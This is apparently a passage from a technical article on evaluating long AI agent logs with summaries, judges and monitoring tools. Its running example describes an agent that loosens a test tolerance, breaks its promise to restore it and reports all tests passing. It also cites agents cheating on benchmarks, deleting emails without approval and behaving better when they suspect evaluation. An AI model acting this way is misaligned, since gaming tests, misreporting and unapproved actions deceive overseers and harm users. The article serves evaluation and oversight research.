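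Asking sooner leaves less room for this, and asking before an action leaves the least, which is a good reason to hold the edit at step 143 until the agent has answered. The evaluator can also require a step number for every change and promise, so software can look up the passage.

In the same paper, a reviewing model also checks each invented reply using only the information available at that point in the run, and rejects replies that depend on anything later. A judge could review the agent's messages this way. If a message at step 160 gives a test result from step 150 as the reason for an edit at step 143, the agent came up with that reason after making the edit.

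### The message may signal a test

A request to list unkept promises is unusual in everyday work, and the agent may infer that someone is evaluating it. If it behaves better when it thinks it is being evaluated, it will look safer in that run than it is.

The evaluator can make the request less conspicuous. Agent products already commonly include planning steps and to-do lists, so a plain "update your plan" should attract less attention than a questionnaire about promises. It would be even better if the developer used the same messages in normal deployment, so that the agent couldn't infer from them that it was being evaluated. Asking a copy of the agent also avoids raising suspicion in the original run, although the copy may still answer more carefully than it otherwise would.

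### A controlled comparison

A search found no published comparison of evaluation runs with and without such messages. The experiments above measure task success, not whether the messages affect misconduct or make the agent suspect it is being tested.

A proper comparison would use the same agent and tasks in three groups:

- runs without messages
- runs with the four questions
- runs with a neutral request of the same length at the same steps, such as listing the files the agent has opened

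The neutral request separates the effect of the questions from the effect of any interruption. The tasks should be ones where the agent is likely to make temporary changes like the one in the tolerance run. For each group, the evaluator would record the success rate, how often the agent left a temporary change in place, and any remark that it might be in a test. The evaluator should remove the messages from the logs before people or models label the behaviour, so that the logs don't reveal which group a run belongs to.

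A second comparison would test whether the messages make the judge more accurate. The same judge would read the runs from the four-question group twice, once with the messages and once without, and the evaluator would compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. A separate test is needed because the messages could improve the agent's conduct without improving the judge's accuracy, or the reverse.

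If agents left temporary changes in place in 20% of runs without messages and 10% of runs with them, the experiment would need about 200 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 runs per group. At 600,000 tokens per run, three groups of 200 would use 360 million tokens.

The evaluator could reduce this by saving each run and its files at step 160, then continuing it in three ways. The three versions would share the same history up to the first message, and the runs would take about 200 million tokens. This would measure the effect of messages only from step 160 onwards, after the agent has already made the promise and the edit.

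## Combining the summaries and reaching a verdict

By this stage, an evaluator of the tolerance run has 240 step records, a list of open promises and perhaps a summary of each of the twelve chunks. To reach a verdict from this material, a judge can summarise the summaries until one short account remains, or score each chunk and combine the scores. It can also read a short timeline of the whole run and look up the original text for anything the timeline leaves unclear.

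### Summarising the summaries

This method comes from work on books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used GPT-3 to summarise small sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could assess the results quickly without reading the book. The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books, but GPT-3 was much weaker than current models.

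*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic adapted the method to detect misuse of Claude. Anthropic had recently given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and some kinds of misuse are visible only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier that reads one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two.

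The system has three stages:

1. A model compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a structured summary of a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This describes the types of activity and any potential harms, and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions.
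3. A person reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The random sample is a useful precaution because a model could cite only the interactions that support its conclusion. The model is also instructed to flag obvious harms that aren't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives under this instruction.

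Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interaction summaries against the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether the activity was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor flaws, and Sumers and colleagues don't give the sample size.

They also call the usage summaries highly reliable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Reviewers opened the original interactions only when a usage summary looked suspicious. This check would reveal false alarms but would miss a harmful user whose summary looked innocent.

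The system reviewed users' activity rather than agent test runs, so its ratings may not carry over. A click farm repeats the same behaviour many times, so the usage summary can reveal it even if a few interaction summaries are poor, but the promise in the tolerance run occurs only once. If each of the twelve chunk summaries had an independent 98% chance of being complete enough, all twelve would be complete enough in only about 78% of runs.

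### Why chunk scores do not add up

Scoring each chunk and averaging the scores is simpler, but a judge that reads only one chunk can't account for later steps that undo or invalidate earlier ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently because of an early decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

Suppose a judge scores the chunks of the tolerance run from 1 to 10. It gives chunk 8, which contains the edit, a 5 and every other chunk a 9, for an average of 8.7. If the agent had restored the tolerance at step 230, the scores could easily have been the same, because chunk 8 would still contain the edit and chunk 12 would still look fine. The average and the lowest score would then be the same in both cases, so neither can be used to determine whether the agent kept its promise.

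In STITCH's reduce stage, a model reads the scored segments together instead of simply averaging their scores. Chunk scores on their own are more useful for deciding where to look, as in METR's investigation.

*DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring every action in a log, both on a scale from 0 for a good action to −2 for one that may ruin the task.

In all-at-once scoring, a model reads the complete log and scores every action in a single call. It is instructed to consider later events, so an action that looked reasonable can lose points if the agent later undid it or made it redundant. In step-by-step scoring, a model assesses each action in a separate call, using only the log up to that point, without the action's result. It therefore has to judge whether the decision was sound given the information the agent had.

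Step-by-step scoring would probably give the edit at step 143 a 0, because the edit follows a plan the agent had just stated. All-at-once scoring should give it a worse score, because the agent never restored the tolerance. An evaluator deciding whether the agent acted reasonably at the time needs step-by-step scoring, while one assessing the final state of the code needs to consider later events.

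Neither method has an obvious place for the broken promise, because failing to restore the tolerance isn't an action. The nearest action is the final report at step 240, where the agent stopped without keeping the promise.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. An agent had to recover a 23-character password and write it to a file. It found two fragments that together made up the password but kept searching and never wrote the file. The all-at-once judge rated one of the later searches as high-quality forensic work. That rating was defensible for the step itself, but the agent needed to write down the answer, and a list of scored actions doesn't include actions the agent never took.

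### Carrying unresolved problems upward

Liu and colleagues' method, DENSE, tracks unfinished work. It groups consecutive steps into subtasks, groups those into larger subtasks, and summarises each group. Unresolved problems carry over to the summary at the next level. DENSE closes a problem only when a later step contains concrete evidence that the agent fixed it. For example, if a task requires a summary file and a chart, both are open problems at first. If the agent later writes the summary file and reads it back, DENSE closes that problem but keeps the missing chart open.

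For the password task, DENSE joined the two fragments and listed writing the file as unfinished. When the agent tried again with this feedback, it wrote the correct password to the file in three tool calls. With each of four other kinds of feedback, it made between 25 and 47 calls and didn't write the file. These results are from one of three repetitions, and DENSE's feedback failed in another.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done in a terminal. Each agent attempted a task, received feedback based on its log, and started again from scratch. The model that wrote the feedback didn't know whether the first attempt had succeeded. The table shows how often each agent passed.

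| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.6% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| All-at-once scores | 44.6% | 62.1% | 73.0% | 47.9% |
| Step-by-step scores | 42.7% | 65.4% | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| DENSE | 52.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 50.9% |

Neither scoring method was consistently better, but in the GPT-5.5 test step-by-step feedback cost about 12 cents per log, compared with 1.4 cents for the other method. DENSE's feedback cost 14 cents and led to the best results with all four agents. In a further test with GPT-5.5, a single summary of the whole log led to a pass rate of 72.7%, three percentage points below DENSE.

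These results show which feedback helps an agent when it tries again, but not which method judges a run most accurately, because feedback can include useful advice even when its verdict is wrong.

An evaluator could adopt DENSE's rule for closing problems, which is much like the rule for the list of open promises. DENSE's rule for shortening, which keeps more detail about unfinished subtasks than about completed ones, is riskier. In the tolerance run, the solver's tests pass, so the subtask containing the edit would look complete, and its summary might omit how the agent made the tests pass. An evaluator should keep the details of any step relevant to the criteria, even if its subtask is complete.

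### Finding the step that caused a failure

Some evaluators want to know whether a run failed and which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* with Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The judges read the logs all at once, one step at a time, or by halving. When halving, the judge decided which half contained the error, split that half again, and continued until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the error, but only 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

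Those results are from models available in early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, and later methods have improved on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a method Ma and colleagues based on causal inference found the right step 36.2% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier methods. The guide still recommends keeping people involved in deciding what caused a failure.

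Halving would work poorly on the tolerance run because the judge can't return to a half it has discarded. The first split, at step 120, leaves all the important steps in the second half. The next split, at step 180, puts the promise and the edit in one half and the final report in the other, so the judge loses evidence it needs whichever half it chooses.

A judge should also be able to cite several steps and explain how they fit together, instead of having to pick a single decisive one. In this case, the promise, the edit and the final report are each unremarkable on their own.

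### SeekJudge: a timeline with lookups

A judge that can return to the log doesn't depend entirely on the summaries. SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built to evaluate agents that operate a computer through its screen, can do this. It separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it.

SeekJudge uses one small model, with 9 billion parameters, in four roles:

- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
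- **Ground** works out what the agent clicked on, so that a pair of screen coordinates becomes, for example, the name of a button.
- **Seek** reads the timeline made from these notes and either gives a verdict or asks a question about one screenshot.
- **Analyze** answers the question. It sees only the question and that screenshot.

Seek adds each answer to its context and can then ask more questions, for up to eight rounds. In its verdict, it gives the run seven scores from 0 to 100, including one for how reliable the evidence of success is and one for how reliable the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one, and a fixed threshold separates success from failure.

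Seek also puts each step into one of nine classes, based partly on what happened later. For example, a wrong operation counts as a "wrong action" if a later step uses its result or it makes the final result wrong. A detour from which the agent recovers doesn't count as an error.

SeekJudge can also provide a reward for training agents, which adds the average of the step scores to the score for the whole run. A wrong action scores −0.15, so one wrong action in a run of 240 steps lowers the average by about 0.0006. A single serious fault therefore has little effect on the average over a long run.

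### How well SeekJudge works

Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with two other judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. For a run with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest single request was about 12,000 tokens, against 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. By extrapolation, SeekJudge could judge a run with about 700 screenshots within a 128,000-token window, while CUAJudge could judge one with about 90.

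The table gives F1 scores on three benchmarks. For whole runs, F1 falls when the judge accepts failed runs or rejects successful ones. For individual steps, it measures how well the judge found the steps that people had marked as errors.

| Judge | CUAStepBench, runs | CUAStepBench, steps | AgentRewardBench, runs | OmniGUIRewardBench, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2 | 38.0 | 76.6 | 85.1 |
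| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 37.9 | 62.6 | 83.8 |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 | 15.5 | 53.6 | 73.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| Human expert | 82.2 | – | – | – |

SeekJudge did well for such a small model. Codex, a coding agent that investigated each run, was more accurate on CUAStepBench but cost about a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench from runs whose outcome was hard to determine, which helps explain why even the human expert scored only 82.2.

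On CUAStepBench, 31% of the runs that SeekJudge accepted had failed, compared with 21% for CUAJudge and 13% for Codex. This is a serious weakness if the evaluator cares most about not passing failed runs. Raising SeekJudge's threshold would reduce these errors but would also reject more successful runs.

In a test with larger models, Wan and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Removing lookups lowered the F1 score for whole runs from 74.9 to 72.6 and the score for steps from 45.7 to 38.7. When they also removed Condense's notes, the scores fell to 67.1 and 34.3. The notes mattered more for the overall verdict, while the lookups mattered more for finding the bad steps. This suggests that an evaluator should work on good records before adding lookups, and that lookups are most useful when the verdict must identify particular steps.

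The earlier finding that extra screenshots from the same run make a judge less accurate helps explain why SeekJudge looks at so few at once. Wan and colleagues tested this with a different judge, CUAJudge with a small open model, on 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to determine the outcome. They always included that screenshot. As they added others, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. It accepted slightly more of the successful runs but also more of the failed ones, so the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%.

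SeekJudge uses screenshots to judge whether an agent completed a task, so these results may not carry over to text logs or to misconduct, but the procedure would be easy to adapt. In the tolerance run, the step records would serve as the timeline, and the judge could request the original text of any step. If the record of step 141 left out the promise, the unexplained edit at step 143 could still prompt the judge to open the steps around it. If the records also left out the edit, nothing in them would prompt the judge to open those steps.

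### Transect: a timeline for human reviewers

Transect also builds a timeline that links back to the log, but it leaves the verdict to a person. Code extracts what the log already records, such as compactions, messages from people and token counts. A model then labels what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defines in advance. The reviewer can click on a label or event to go to the original passage.

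In October 2026, Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on the AI research run mentioned earlier. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to invent a way to detect harmful changes in data and write a paper about it. The main agent produced 580 outputs, launched sub-agents 79 times and went through 8 compactions. A human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly to solve practical problems such as missing permissions.

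Claude Opus 4.7 also labelled the outputs. It read each one five times, together with up to three outputs on either side, and each time chose the main research activity from ten categories or "Other". All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The timeline shows the most common label for each output and marks where the labels differed. Labels from repeated readings by one model can match and still be wrong. The judge was the same model as the agent, so both may miss the same things.

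Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting" and 27 for "evidence interpretation". In both, the agent planned theory for a detector it had already proposed, and handed the work to a sub-agent.

This suggests that the agent spent little effort on new ideas, but Pilditch and colleagues do not treat it as proof. Each output could have only one label, so the judge would have missed any hypothesising in an output that was mainly about something else. The original evaluators had independently concluded that their agents produced thorough negative findings rather than new ideas, which makes the result more believable.

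The evaluation generated almost 13 million tokens, but the breakdown by activity uses a different count, which totals 14.5 million "new-work tokens". Reviewing the agent's own paper took 7.8 million of these and writing it took 2.9 million, together about three quarters of the total. Coming up with solutions took only about 22,000.

The tool can also help reviewers find problems that activity labels wouldn't reveal. A check of the paper's 46 references against public databases left 18 unconfirmed, compared with 4 of the 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. Reviewers can then check the unconfirmed references by hand, since some may be real.

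Another scanner tracked files that one agent wrote and another later read. It found that a sub-agent opened a review of the paper after being told to fix five major and four minor problems. This doesn't show whether the sub-agent fixed any of them, so a reviewer would still have to read the later edits.

Activity labels alone wouldn't identify the edit in the tolerance run, so the evaluator would also need a scanner that detects edits to tests, and perhaps another that detects promises. The ICML keynote recommends a similar starting point, in which experts first settle the success criteria and what the evaluation is meant to show, and software then prepares evidence with links to the log. The keynote doesn't specify where helping a reviewer ends and automated judgement begins.

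### Docent: checking how the analysis was done

A verdict with good citations can still come from a poor analysis. A coding agent that analyses logs may select the wrong runs or pick examples that suit its conclusion, and its final answer may not show these mistakes. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes how Docent addresses this by making each stage of the analysis visible.

An analysis plan consists mainly of query steps, which select and group data with ordinary code, and reading steps, in which a model analyses that data and cites the passages behind its claims. The evaluator can inspect the plan, including the model's instructions, before any reading step starts. In Transluce's demonstration, a plan selected 200 runs that had solved problems in a coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 then scored each run from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating and explained its score with links to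 the log.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the tool's documentation, shows how to combine such results. For 100 logs, there are 100 separate model calls, and one more call reads all the answers and groups them. This resembles Anthropic's two levels of summary, but it is meant to find patterns across runs rather than connect distant steps in one run. A reading step can also insert a full log into the model's context, though for a log as long as the tolerance run's, the evaluator might have to supply the step records instead.

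### A verdict on the tolerance run

The table compares the three ways of reaching a verdict on the tolerance run, assuming 500 tokens per chunk summary and lookups of steps 141, 143 and 240.

| Method | What the final judge reads | If a detail is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the summaries | About 6,000 tokens | The judge can't recover it |
| Combine chunk scores | Twelve numbers | The judge can't recover it |
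| Read step records and look up passages | 36,000 tokens of records and 7,500 of original text | The judge can open the original step, if something prompts it to |

None of these studies compares all three methods on the same logs. Step records with lookups still seem the best choice for a single long run, because they let the judge see distant steps together and check the exact wording. Once the records exist, the final judgement takes only 43,500 tokens. Summarising the summaries makes more sense when an evaluator wants to find patterns across hundreds of runs.

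Suppose the criterion is that the agent must not weaken the tests, and must report any change to them that it leaves in place. The verdict should list each finding with a source pointer:

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| The agent promised to restore the tolerance before finishing | Step 141, entries 281–282 |
| It changed `atol` from 0.000001 to 0.001 in `tests/test_solver.py` | Step 143, entries 285–286 |
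| It never changed the value back | No later edit to the file in steps 144–240; the final copy contains 0.001 |
| It reported that all tests pass, without mentioning the wider tolerance | Step 240, entries 479–480 |

The judge can then write: "Fail. The agent weakened a test, broke its promise to restore it, and left this out of its final report. The log does not show whether it forgot or never intended to keep the promise."

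The third finding needs a different kind of source from the others, because no passage in the log shows that something didn't happen. The verdict has to describe the search that found no later edit and the comparison with the final file, so that a reviewer can repeat both checks.

Software can confirm that the cited entries exist and contain the quoted words. A person should then read the three steps, which would take a little over 20 minutes to read in full. They should also open a few steps that the verdict doesn't cite, as Anthropic's reviewers do, because the citations lead only to evidence that the judge has already noticed.

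## How lost detail changes a verdict

The failing verdict on the tolerance run depends on three facts: the agent promised to restore the tolerance, edited it, and never changed it back. If a summary omits any of these, even a careful judge can reach the wrong verdict.

| Missing | Summary | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | At step 143 the agent loosened a test's tolerance without explanation. It never restored the old value, and it reported that all tests pass. | Fail: the agent deliberately tampered with a test |
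| The edit | The agent planned a temporary change to a test's tolerance, finished the remaining modules and reported that all tests pass. | Pass: nothing shows that it changed a test |
| The failure to restore | The agent said it would loosen a tolerance for now and restore it before finishing. It made the edit at step 143 and later reported that all tests pass. | Pass: the change was temporary |
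| Nothing | The agent promised to restore the tolerance, made the edit, never restored the old value and reported that all tests pass. | Fail: the agent broke its own commitment and did not report it |

Every sentence in the first three summaries is true, so a reviewer checking them against the log would find no errors. The first and last summaries both lead to a fail, but the first makes the agent look worse than the log supports. A developer reading the first might investigate deception when the agent may only have needed a reminder to undo temporary changes.

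The failure to restore is the easiest of the three facts to lose because no step in the log records it. The list of open promises is meant to catch it.

### How the detail gets lost

Most of the evidence on omission comes from studies of compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user instructions into chats and agent logs, mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and had several systems shorten the text. The instructions limited how the model could do its task, for example by requiring approval before it acted. On average, the shortened versions kept only 17% of the instructions. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

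Compaction summaries lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An evaluator looking for misconduct needs the last two kinds most.

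An evaluator's summariser has a different job and may do better if it is prompted to record rules and promises. But *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) points out that a summariser still has to guess what will matter if it runs before the evaluator has settled on a question. A better prompt may also not be enough. Wang and colleagues' summariser kept fewer than 40% of the instructions in the chats even when it was prompted to look for them. A separate extractor that stored them outside the summary kept about 90%, which is good evidence for storing the list of open promises separately too.

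Routine work can crowd out a rare event. Wang and colleagues lengthened the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. On logs from a tool-using agent, the share of instructions that survived started near 90% and fell as the history grew. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, shortened the summary instead, using simulated agent sessions. The rule that the agent had to follow survived in 88% of summaries with a 300-word limit and in 23% with a 15-word limit. A 500-word summary of the tolerance run would have about two words per step, so the summariser would have to skip most steps entirely. (The scarcity of "hypothesising" labels in the Transect case may partly have a similar cause.)

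Summarisers also drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did this even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The models are now old, and scientific papers differ from agent logs. But a similar loss would matter in the tolerance run, where "All tests pass" is true only with a margin a thousand times wider than the original.

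A summary can also make the original seem more coherent than it is. For example, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, asked a model to classify 74 Japanese medical videos as real or fake from their transcripts. The model accepted 1 of the 64 fake videos as real when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries, and its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%. The summaries had fewer emotional and conversational cues, and technical terms stood out more. Wake and colleagues suggest that this made the fake videos seem more coherent and authoritative.

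The judge also accepted more of the real videos when it read summaries (8 of 10, up from 4), so summaries seem to have made it more likely to accept any video, real or fake. When a model quoted relevant sentences instead of summarising, the judge accepted only 9 fake videos. The study was small, used small models, and had one person label all the videos, but it suggests that direct quotes are safer than paraphrase, because paraphrasing an agent's hesitant or contradictory messages could make its work look more reliable than it was.

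Summaries of conversations often lose the time and order of events. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) found that only 3% of dates, times and durations survived word for word, compared with 8% of names and 5% of events. Adding a sentence that told the summariser to copy dates, times and durations raised their survival rate to 62%, and accuracy on questions about when something happened rose from 15.6% to 47.0%. In the tolerance run, the sentence "The agent loosened the tolerance and said it would restore it" could make the promise look like an excuse made after the edit. Including step numbers prevents this by showing which came first.

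A summary of an agent's log can hide how much of the work is done. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognised when they should finish. With the full history, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples. With a summary and a context limit of about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 44.6%. With just the most recent history and the same limit, it stopped in 77.2%. The experiment tested agents, but a judge reading the same summary might also mistake finished work for unfinished work.

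A summary that keeps every event may still mislead a judge if it reports them out of order. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used narrative passages, GPT-6-Luna correctly identified the temporal relation in 43.6% of event pairs told in order and 28.2% of those told in reverse. The difference was not significant after the study controlled for other factors, but according to the paper, those controls could have hidden a real effect.

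Wang and colleagues describe an agent log in which a summary gave the user a goal that the user never stated. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. The compaction summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. An evaluator's summariser could similarly attribute to the agent a goal that the agent never stated. A search found no experiment that counts invented motives in model-written summaries.

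### What repeated compression does to the facts

Suppose an evaluator summarises a log in three stages, and each stage keeps a given fact with probability 0.95. The fact survives all three stages with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The chance that several facts all survive is:

P = p^(s × f)

Here p is the chance that one stage keeps one fact, s is the number of stages and f is the number of facts. In the tolerance run, the chance that all three facts survive is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The judge would have about a 10% chance of receiving any given one of the three incomplete summaries in the table, and about a 6% chance of receiving a summary with two or more facts missing. To keep all three facts with probability 0.95, each stage would have to keep each fact with probability 0.994.

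The formula assumes losses are independent. Losing one fact must not make losing another more likely, and a fact that survives one stage must have the same chance of surviving the next.

The first condition fails when a summariser keeps or drops related facts together. If it always did this with the three facts, all three would survive with probability 0.86 instead of 0.63, but in the other 14% of cases the judge would see no sign of a problem.

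Salle and colleagues tested repeated compaction on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules on average, and all three in 80% of compactions. Independent losses at that rate would remove all three about 75% of the time, so the 80% figure isn't strong evidence that the rules disappear together. The choice of summariser made a much larger difference, as Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 rules on average and never all three.

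The same experiment suggests that the second condition fails too. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The first compaction kept 69% of the rules. If every later one had also kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have been left by the tenth, but 36% were. A rule that survives the first summary seems more likely to survive the next, perhaps because it is already in a short list that the model can copy. The comparison is rough, because the mix of models and runs changes as the number of compactions grows.

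Running the same summariser several times may not help much either, because it can repeat its mistakes. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated answers to the same prompts. When the model made something up in one set of summaries of financial texts, the repeated answers had the same overall meaning in 99% of cases. This is weak evidence, since the software compared overall similarity and might have treated two summaries with different figures as the same.

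### TRACE: compression as a guide to the full log

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses compression to help a judge notice danger signs scattered across a run. It describes three patterns, all of which appear in the tolerance run: the evidence may be in only a few steps, the consequences may appear much later, or steps that look safe on their own may be dangerous together.

TRACE uses two models, a compressor and a reader. The compressor reads the full log and produces 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers. The reader then receives the original log followed by these vectors and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The researchers train the system on runs labelled safe or unsafe, so the compressor learns to store whatever helps the reader predict the label. The reader still needs the original log because the vectors lose local detail.

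TRACE had the highest accuracy on all three safety benchmarks with each of the four small models tested, beating the strongest alternative by up to 12.6 percentage points. MAGE, one of the alternatives, updates a 512-token text memory during the run, so it selects what to keep before the run has ended. In a separate test, as the texts got longer, MAGE's safety score fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from about 79% to 76%.

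These texts were still much shorter than a long agent log. The longest setting in the separate test began at about 8,000 words, compared with 450,000 for the tolerance run. The test also placed the most relevant paragraphs first. Runs in R-Judge, one of the three main benchmarks, average only two or three turns. On that benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 93.4% with TRACE and 92.4% after ordinary fine-tuning without compression.

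Removing the vectors cut TRACE's accuracy on R-Judge to 47.9%, but this drop probably overstates how much they help. Most of TRACE's training goes into the compressor, so without it the reader is almost untrained.

The results support using compression to guide a judge through the log, but not to replace the log. TRACE also can't help when the log is too long for the reader's context window. The tolerance run, for example, would not fit in a 200,000-token window. People can't read the vectors either, so a reviewer can't check them or trace them back to a step. Step records with lookups avoid both problems.

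### What the agent still knew when it acted

Details can be lost from the agent's context as well as from the judge's summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent no longer receives information that a compaction discards. The full log still contains that information, so a judge who reads the full log may assume that the agent knew something it could no longer see.

Wang and colleagues ran the email task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait for approval. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary lost the instruction and 8% of those where the summary kept it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Some deletions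 probably continued because some summaries still described deletion as the task.

Chen found the same pattern with seven models and rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was fully visible, but after compaction models broke rules in 30% of sessions. Three models checked whether 81 of the compaction summaries kept the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it was dropped. These were simulated sessions with deliberately short summaries, so rates in ordinary use may be lower. Rules in the system message, which the software did not compact, remained as effective as before.

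The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the agent. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An evaluator who missed this could blame the agent for the summariser's mistake.

Compaction doesn't excuse everything an agent does in a long run. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. The judge should check whether the rule was still in the agent's context when the agent broke it.

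If a compaction at step 200 of the tolerance run replaces everything before it with a summary, the judge should interpret the final report according to what that summary contained.

| Contents of the agent's summary | What the judge can conclude about step 240 |
|---|---|
| The promise and the edit | The agent had both in its context and mentioned neither |
| The edit only | The agent could have reported the wider tolerance, but had no record of its promise |
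| Neither | The agent had no record of either, so its report is not evidence of concealment |

The run fails the criterion in all three cases, because the test is still weaker and the final report doesn't mention it. But in the third case, the developer should probably fix the compaction before changing the agent's behaviour. The agent might have rediscovered the edit by comparing the file with an earlier version, but it couldn't have recovered the promise this way, because that existed only in its context.

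To make this distinction, the judge needs the exact summary that the agent received. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) tells developers to log the prompts and outputs of such summaries for audits. The evaluator should save these prompts and outputs with the run and mark each compaction in the step records. If the summary from step 200 is missing, the judge should state in the verdict that the log doesn't show whether the agent still had its promise in context at step 240.

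## Testing the summaries before relying on them

A reviewer who checks a summary sentence by sentence won't notice what it leaves out, so an evaluator needs several kinds of test. Each of these can find problems that the earlier ones miss:

1. Check that every source pointer leads to a passage that supports its sentence.
2. Have people rate accuracy and completeness separately.
3. Ask detailed questions that the summary should answer.
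4. Insert known events into copies of the logs and see whether the summaries keep them.
5. On logs short enough to read whole, compare the judge's verdict from the log with its verdict from the summary.

### Source pointers and human ratings

Once software has confirmed that a cited passage exists, a person or a second model has to decide whether it supports the whole summary sentence. In the tolerance run, step 143 supports the claim that the agent loosened the tolerance, but not the claim that it did so because the test was failing. If one sentence contains both claims, splitting it and giving each claim its own pointer makes it clear that the second is unsupported.

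Pointers also seem to make the summariser less likely to invent findings. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that language models scanning a log sometimes claim to find things that aren't there, and that requiring citations helps reduce this.

Accuracy and completeness need separate ratings because a single quality score can hide an omission, as in the three faulty summaries of the tolerance run. Anthropic's reviewers rated the two separately (96% and 98%) when they checked summaries of Claude's activity. To rate completeness, people should read the log and list what matters before they see the summary, which might otherwise influence their list. One 50,000-token chunk of the tolerance run would take about two and a half hours to read, so most evaluators will have to rate a sample of chunks.

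### Questions the summary should answer

A rater may not notice that a summary leaves out a file name or a number, but a direct question about that detail will show that it is missing. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory systems this way. It uses 208 real agent runs from six kinds of task, including software engineering, web browsing and games. The logs average about 57,500 tokens, and the longest has almost a million. Annotators with research experience in language-model agents wrote 12 questions for each log, 2,496 in total, and a second annotator reviewed them.

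The questions are of four types. The examples here apply them to the tolerance run.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: when things happened and in what order | 839 | At which step did the agent change `atol`? |
| Causal inference: what an action depended on | 596 | Had the slow test finished before the edit? |
| State updating: how something changed | 647 | What was the value of `atol` at steps 1, 143 and 240? |
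| State abstraction: the main points without the repetition | 414 | Which temporary changes were still in place at the end? |

None of these types covers the agent's stated reasons, so an evaluator should add questions such as "What did the agent promise to do before finishing?"

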